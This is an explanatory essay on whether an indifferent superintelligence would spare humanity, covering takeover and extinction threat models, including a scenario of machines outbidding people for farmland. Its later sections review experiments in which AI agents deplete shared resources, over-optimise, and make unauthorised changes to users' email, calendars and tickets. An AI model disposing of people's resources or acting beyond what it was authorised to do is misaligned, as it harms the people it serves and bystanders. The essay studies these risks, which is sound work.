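Yudkowsky's 2024 MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies to the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight because Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The essay compares this sunlight to 77 dollars, which is the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune of about 170 billion dollars. Arnault will not send a stranger 77 dollars merely because it is a tiny part of his fortune. Even if he gave money away at random, 77 dollars at a time, it would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are many more things than that to spend it on.

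The reply succeeds against the argument it addresses. The size of the Solar System doesn't protect people from an AI that gives them no weight at all, because such an AI has no reason to accept even a tiny loss to spare them.

But very little concern for people would be enough for an AI to spare them. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. If an AI values each unit of energy equally, and people's survival is worth more to it than that fraction, its best plan is to let that sunlight reach Earth. For this reason, some AI safety researchers who take the danger of an AI takeover seriously doubt that it would kill everyone. People spend about a tenth of a percent of the world economy on conservation, which most of them care little about, and that share is roughly two million times as large as the fraction of sunlight Earth receives. Training may give an AI a messy collection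 of preferences, as evolution gave people, and some of them could favour the civilisation that built it.

An AI with a slight preference might value something like human beings rather than people as they are, and it might get more of that from other creatures it designed. Or it might want humanity to survive but keep only a few thousand people. When cars replaced horses, people kept some because they liked them, but the number of horses fell steeply. An AI could also have a slight preference against people, and with so few resources at stake, that would be decisive too.

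Yudkowsky's essay points out that human bodies run on 0.8 terawatts, only about one two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that wanted to keep everyone alive could do so without a Dyson sphere or any resources from space. Both sides accept that sparing people would take few resources. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care about people at all, and about whether it would care about what people themselves want.

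### Whether people could pay their way

People might also buy their sunlight by working for the AI. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In the MIRI essay's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to supply itself with 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and the less productive Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia bakes extra buns and exchanges them for some of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia gets the same food for 25 hours of work and Sylvania for 45.

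Ricardo's result compares trade with no trade, not with taking the other country's land. Suppose people can use a plot to make goods worth 50 dollars to an AI, while the AI could use the same plot to make goods worth 77 dollars. Buying the goods is better for the AI than ignoring the people, but taking the plot is better still, unless taking it costs more than the extra gain. Yudkowsky gives the European settlement of the Americas as a case where the newcomers could gain more from the land than from the labour of the people who lived there.

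Trade therefore protects people only if they offer something the AI can't get more efficiently by using their land and sunlight itself, or if they can make those resources hard to seize. Both conditions may hold for early systems, which depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, but they become harder to meet as machines take over that work.

Other arguments for expecting safety rely on partners outside the Earth, and they are weak because nobody has evidence that such partners exist or of what they would reward. One such argument is that an AI might spare people in case it later met another civilisation that would reward it for doing so.

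### Waste heat and haste

An AI might lose more by limiting its early industry to keep the Earth habitable than by leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere. It would have to build up that industry, starting on the Earth, before it could surround the Sun. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people now use about 19 terawatts of energy. The table shows what would happen if machines on the Earth started at 20 terawatts and doubled their use every year.

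| Years | Power (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 8% | 5 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 10 °C |

The heat the Earth radiates into space rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C). To radiate 10 percent more heat, its temperature has to rise by a factor of 1.1^0.25, or about 1.024, which is a warming of about 6 °C. Machines would reach that level of extra heat between the ninth and tenth years. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so the actual warming would probably be much greater.

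The yearly doubling is an assumption. At the average pace of the past 75 years, one doubling every 29 years, the first six doublings would take over 170 years. Machines that build more machines could shorten the doubling time, but nobody knows by how much.

The calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth, such as nuclear power or power from orbiting collectors. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they are limited by space. If panels covered all the world's land and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they would supply about 4,000 terawatts. The machines in the example would need more than that in the eighth year.

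An AI could avoid both problems by moving its industry into space early. If this delayed it by a month and its power doubled every year, it would have about 6 percent less power at every later date until its growth ended. The delay would matter little to a patient AI without rivals, because a month is only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the roughly five billion years the Sun will keep shining, a smaller fraction than the Earth's share of the sunlight. But an AI in a race could lose everything by waiting, because a rival a month ahead might seize the resources both wanted.

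Slight concern for people could therefore be enough to save them from a single secure AI, but might not be enough if several AIs compete. Similarly, a farmer who spares part of a meadow is at a disadvantage against a neighbour who ploughs everything.

### Losing the farmland

An AI could kill people without attacking them, since people die if they lose their food, water or breathable air. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans according to who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody.

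In their example of unintended extinction, robots become common assistants, win legal rights in more and more places, and join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all paid work, and people become a minority of consumers and voters. In one region after another, landowners find that solar panels and other equipment for machines earn more than crops. Food runs short, and in some regions pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines. Machines kill some people who revolt. Most of the others starve or die of other side effects within a few years of the end of farming.

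The resource argument still applies in this scenario, even though no single AI takes over and none has to be superintelligent. This is because people can't prevent the loss of resources once they have neither money nor votes.

A rough calculation shows why machines might outbid people for land. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels completely covering this area would supply about 50 kilowatts on average, while a person needs 0.1 kilowatts of food energy. A machine economy that could use all that electricity might pay far more for the plot than a person with an ordinary income could.

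At present, owners have little reason to convert most farmland, because demand for electricity is limited and roofs and deserts have plenty of room. Governments can also forbid it. Critch and Tsimerman's story therefore depends on demand outgrowing the other sites and on people losing political control, and it gives no estimate of how likely either is.

### How people and AI differ as takers of resources

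People's treatment of wildlife is the main real example of how a powerful taker of resources affects others, but an AI would differ from humanity in ways that could make it more or less dangerous.

Machines don't eat plants, so an AI could take much less plant growth than people do for each unit of energy it uses. It could run in deserts or in orbit, and it has no use for meat and milk, whose production occupies much of the world's land. But people's need for plants also limits the damage they do. Farmers who poison their soil or water go hungry, and everyone needs breathable air. Machines depend much less on a living environment, so an indifferent AI would have less reason to avoid damaging it. It might take less of the plant growth that HANPP measures but do far more harm for each unit it takes.

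Unlike voles in a farmer's field, people can bargain with or sue the owners of machines, switch the machines off, and notice a danger years before it reaches them. They also build the machines and influence their goals. These differences are strong reasons to expect less harm, at least while people keep control. But an AI that would otherwise have ignored people might act against them if their resistance threatened its plans.

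Humanity isn't one agent with one goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that evolved agents, including individual people, have no single utility function and no separate part of the mind that stores their values, unlike the unitary optimizer that scenarios of instrumental convergence tend to assume. If AI systems turn out to have similarly mixed motives, they may be less single-minded than that optimizer. Yudkowsky answers that many individuals are easygoing but humanity as a whole is not. Over the centuries it has spread across more land, made stronger metals and pursued whatever opportunities some of its members wanted.

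Having many agents can make harm more or less likely. Competing farmers, companies and countries find it hard to spare resources that a rival would take. They also restrain one another, and those who care about wildlife can buy land or change laws. A single AI that controlled everything could spare the Earth without losing out to a competitor, but nobody could correct it if it chose not to.

People have eliminated or displaced a large part of the world's wildlife even though many of them wanted to protect it. An agent with the same power and needs but no wish to protect wildlife would presumably do more harm. But the recovery of wolves and whales shows that modest concern can help a great deal where protection requires little sacrifice, which supports the view that slight concern from an AI might be enough to protect people.

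Growth in demand may be the most important difference. A person can eat only so much, so the harvest grew roughly in step with population over the twentieth century. Machines have no such limit, and factories can make them faster than people have children. The past therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI economy would stop at a fifth of any resource. The species–energy curve also does not help predict what would happen to people, because it estimates how many species remain, not which ones.

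## Measurements on artificial agents and data centres

Researchers can study an indifferent agent on a small scale by giving a program a goal in a simulated world and recording what else changes. The earliest experiments described here used programs that learned a game by trial and error. Recent ones use language models that share a resource or manage someone's email.

### Side effects in a simulated world

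*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases its test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns never change, while others repeat or spread, so a small disturbance can have effects far away. The agent moves around the grid and adds or removes cells next to it. It earns points for filling blue squares with living cells or for removing red cells, depending on the level.

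Green patterns often lie in between. By design, the agent neither gains nor loses points when it destroys them, so they stand in for the voles.

Wainwright and Eckersley score the damage by running each level with and without the agent. They compare where green cells tend to be over the 1,000 steps after each run, and calculate how far the cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. Destroying a pattern therefore raises the score much more than shifting it slightly. A score of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the most damage possible on that level.

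They also trained agents that lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows averages over 100 levels without random growth, each played ten times.

| Penalty | Creation task completed | Damage | Removal task completed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.35 | 76% | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 42% | 0.21 | 70% | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | 27% | 0.13 | 53% | 0.10 |

In the creation task, a penalty of 1.0 reduced damage by 40 percent and work by an eighth, so damage per unit of work fell by about a third. Doubling the penalty barely reduced damage per unit of work any further, and the agent did less damage mainly because it did less work. In the removal task, damage per unit of work kept falling as the penalty increased, by nearly half in total.

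The damage the agents caused fell by 30 to 50 percent early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their goals. It did not fall further as they continued to improve at the task.

The penalty also backfired on levels where yellow cells appeared at random. Because the penalty applied to any change from the starting state, the agent destroyed new yellow cells to restore that state. In the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised disturbance to yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91.

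Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried a different penalty in the same game. Their agent loses points when an action changes how well it could pursue some unrelated goal:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × |value after acting − value after doing nothing|

The two values are estimates of how well the agent could do at the unrelated goal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A program generated that goal from images of the game, without any information about which patterns mattered. The penalty depends on the size of the change, so the agent loses points whether its ability rises or falls. In principle, this discourages it from gathering resources useful for other goals.

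The results below are relative to an agent trained without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Removal | About the same | About 75% |
| Creation, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Creation, with random growth | 111% | 39% |

On two of the four tasks, the penalty reduced damage by more than half and the agent earned more reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty incidentally helped it learn. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because in a second experiment on the easiest creation task the agent did just over half the usual damage, compared with 28 percent in the first. The researchers also tested agents on the same levels used for training. When they made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

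Both experiments count against the premise that intentions hardly change harm per unit. A general reluctance to change things lowered that harm considerably, even though nobody told the agents what to protect. But the agents did not need anything that the green patterns used. They destroyed the patterns for being in the way, so the game tests carelessness more than competition for resources.

### Language models that share a resource

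Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave language models a resource they could exhaust. In one version of their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Together the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If they catch 60 a month, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and they take the last fish in the third month. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

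The researchers tested 15 models, with five runs of each version. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53 percent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 percent. Most models never did. Several used it all up in the first month and so got a sixth of what they could have taken over the year.

Poor reasoning explains much of this. The instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation, and the models that did worst in the simulation also did worst on a separate test of choosing a sustainable catch. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and this lengthened survival by four months on average. They describe this as moral reasoning about what would happen if everybody did the same, but the sentence also gave the agents a number that many had failed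 to work out.

In a further experiment, Piatti and colleagues had four copies of GPT-4o manage the resource for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 percent (8 of 15) to 33 percent (5 of 15). This is only weak evidence about indifference, because a difference of three runs could easily be chance and the newcomer had also missed the earlier discussions.

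*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and kept the instructions the same while changing the supply. Four copies of a model, which cannot communicate, each manage electricity for a user with a private battery and access to a shared reserve. Each copy must keep its own service running as long as possible. The agents are warned that heavy use of the reserve can reduce future capacity for the whole group, but they are not asked to protect it.

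After using their own batteries, the four agents normally need 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. The researchers varied how fast the reserve refilled and ran each model ten times in each condition, with 24 rounds per run. They made 180 runs in total, including two additional checks. The table shows how far below its fastest-refilling level the reserve was on average.

| Most the reserve can regain per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
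|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents had the same needs and instructions throughout, but they ran the reserve down once it could no longer replace what they needed. They could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do if they planned ahead. Users who value service ten rounds from now at 60 percent of service today preserve the reserve in all four conditions, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Users who value it at 35 percent deplete the reserve about as much as Grok did. The models acted as if they were impatient, although their instructions were to keep the service going.

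This experiment supports the weaker claim that more capture means more harm when other things are equal. But the agents harmed only themselves, since nobody else depended on the reserve. They also could not request more than they still needed, so the experiment does not show whether they would have taken more without that limit.

### Taking more than enough

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, stop when they have enough. Each task had ten trials of 100 steps. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities near their targets while both drifted at random. Overshooting and falling short both lowered its reward.

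In one trial, GPT-4o mini started adding 10 units to one of the quantities, then 15, 20 and 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. In another task, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided ten units a step between two goods, each of which became less valuable as it accumulated. It began with a balanced split but soon put all ten units into one good, and it ended with 1,076 of that good and 154 of the other.

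Both models usually succeeded when they had only one target. An explicit hint about balance helped a lot on the task with two goods, though GPT-4o mini still put everything into one good in at least one trial. On a task with renewable food, one model consumed too little and the other too much, but neither exhausted the supply.

These examples resemble the machine that turns everything into paperclips, but the cause seems different. In the argument about indifferent AI, a system gathers resources because they help it reach its goal, whereas these models lowered their own rewards by taking more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its previous answers instead of responding to the situation. A system that did this while managing real resources could still cause damage.

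The paper gives examples but no failure rates, so it does not show how common the problem is. It describes the models as neglecting the second target, but Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write in their online summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that this happened only sometimes. In the trial with the runaway quantity, GPT-4o mini kept the other quantity close to its target.

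### Unauthorised changes in office work

Language models can also cause damage without taking any resource. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each model tried each task once, for 2,211 runs. The researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program flagged all others. For example, a model might cancel a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one, or comment on an internal ticket when the user wanted only a reply to a customer.

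The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 39 percent on tasks with ambiguous requests, despite instructions to ask for clarification, and 8 percent on the other tasks.

Models that were about equally useful differed a good deal in how often they overstepped. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88 percent of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 24 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent. Someone who knew only how much work each model had done could not have predicted this difference.

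In a smaller test on 115 tasks, a prompt that required confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but it also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. The SafeLife results showed a similar trade-off.

These percentages measure breaches of permission regardless of how serious they were, so an unwanted comment on a ticket counts as much as a confidential email sent to the wrong person. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the user's workspace.

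### How to separate capture from intention

None of these experiments varies resource capture and intention separately while measuring harm to bystanders. In SafeLife, the penalties changed both how much the agents did and how carefully. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed the supply but not the instructions. Piatti and colleagues changed the newcomer's instructions, but the newcomer could then also catch more fish.

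A better experiment could add villagers who eat what the agent leaves in the fishing lake but have no say in how much it catches. The researchers would assign the agent a fixed catch of 25, 50, 75 or 95 percent of the sustainable yield. Its instructions would either tell it to care about the villagers, tell it to give them no weight, or not mention them. The agent would still choose when and where to fish, and whether to use a slower net that spares the fish the villagers rely on. The researchers would measure harm by counting the villagers who go hungry.

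Suppose that 10 villagers go hungry when an indifferent agent takes 25 percent, and 60 go hungry when it takes 75 percent. If a caring agent leaves 8 and 55 hungry at the same catch sizes, the size of the catch predicts harm much better than the instruction does. If a caring agent leaves none hungry at the smaller catch and 5 at the larger one, the instruction matters more.

The researchers would then repeat the experiment without fixed catches, because an agent that cares about the villagers might help them mainly by catching less. They should also vary how much slower the careful net is, because an agent with only slight concern might spare the villagers when doing so reduces the catch by 1 percent but not when it reduces it by half.

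Two problems from the existing experiments would need attention. First, researchers could mistake arithmetic errors for indifference, so the agents would have to pass a test on how the lake works. Second, an agent may not adopt the intention it is instructed to have. A language model that has learned to be considerate may spare the villagers even after being told to ignore them. Agents trained from scratch, as in SafeLife, avoid this second problem because the researchers decide what earns a reward.

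### How much electricity data centres use

The simulated agents use almost no physical resources of their own, but the computers that run AI do use them. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which is 1.5 percent of the world total and an average of 47 gigawatts. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports a 17 percent rise in 2025, which implies about 485 terawatt-hours, or an average of 55 gigawatts. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photos and stream films.

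Human appropriation of plant growth (HANPP) is equivalent to about 14 terawatts, roughly 250 times the 55 gigawatts that data centres use. If data centres' use kept growing by 17 percent a year, it would reach that level in about 35 years. Data centres also take very little plant growth. Solar panels supplying their power, at about 25 watts per square metre, would cover some 2,200 square kilometres. If the panels replaced average vegetation, they would increase HANPP by about 0.01 percent.

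AI accounts for much of the recent growth. According to the trade publication Enlit, electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, while the energy needed per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If both figures apply to the same work, these centres did about 15 times as much of it as the year before (1.5 × 10). This is relative decoupling, because total use still rose. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple, although supply chain shortages make even faster growth less likely in the near term.

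### Health damage from the power supply

The harm this electricity does to people depends mostly on its source. The table shows estimated deaths if each source alone powered all data centres, calculated by multiplying 485 terawatt-hours by Our World in Data's death rates from accidents and air pollution.

| Source of all the electricity | Deaths from a year's supply |
|---|---|
| Coal | About 12,000 |
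| Gas | About 1,400 |
| Nuclear | About 15 |
| Solar | About 10 |

These figures don't estimate how many people data centres kill, because data centres use electricity from a mixture of sources and the death rates for coal and solar power are probably too low. But the choice of fuel clearly matters far more than a 17 percent rise in demand. Location matters too, since a gas turbine near a city pollutes the air of more people than the same turbine in a desert.

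Companies, power suppliers and governments choose the fuel, the site and how much computing to do. If a company stopped running a language model and used the same chips just as heavily to forecast the weather, the power station would emit the same pollution. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to make paperclips would cause the same pollution as one whose goal was people's welfare, if both used the same amount of electricity from the same source. The health damage is therefore evidence about how people supply power to machines, and would be evidence about an AI's aims only if the AI made any of these choices itself.
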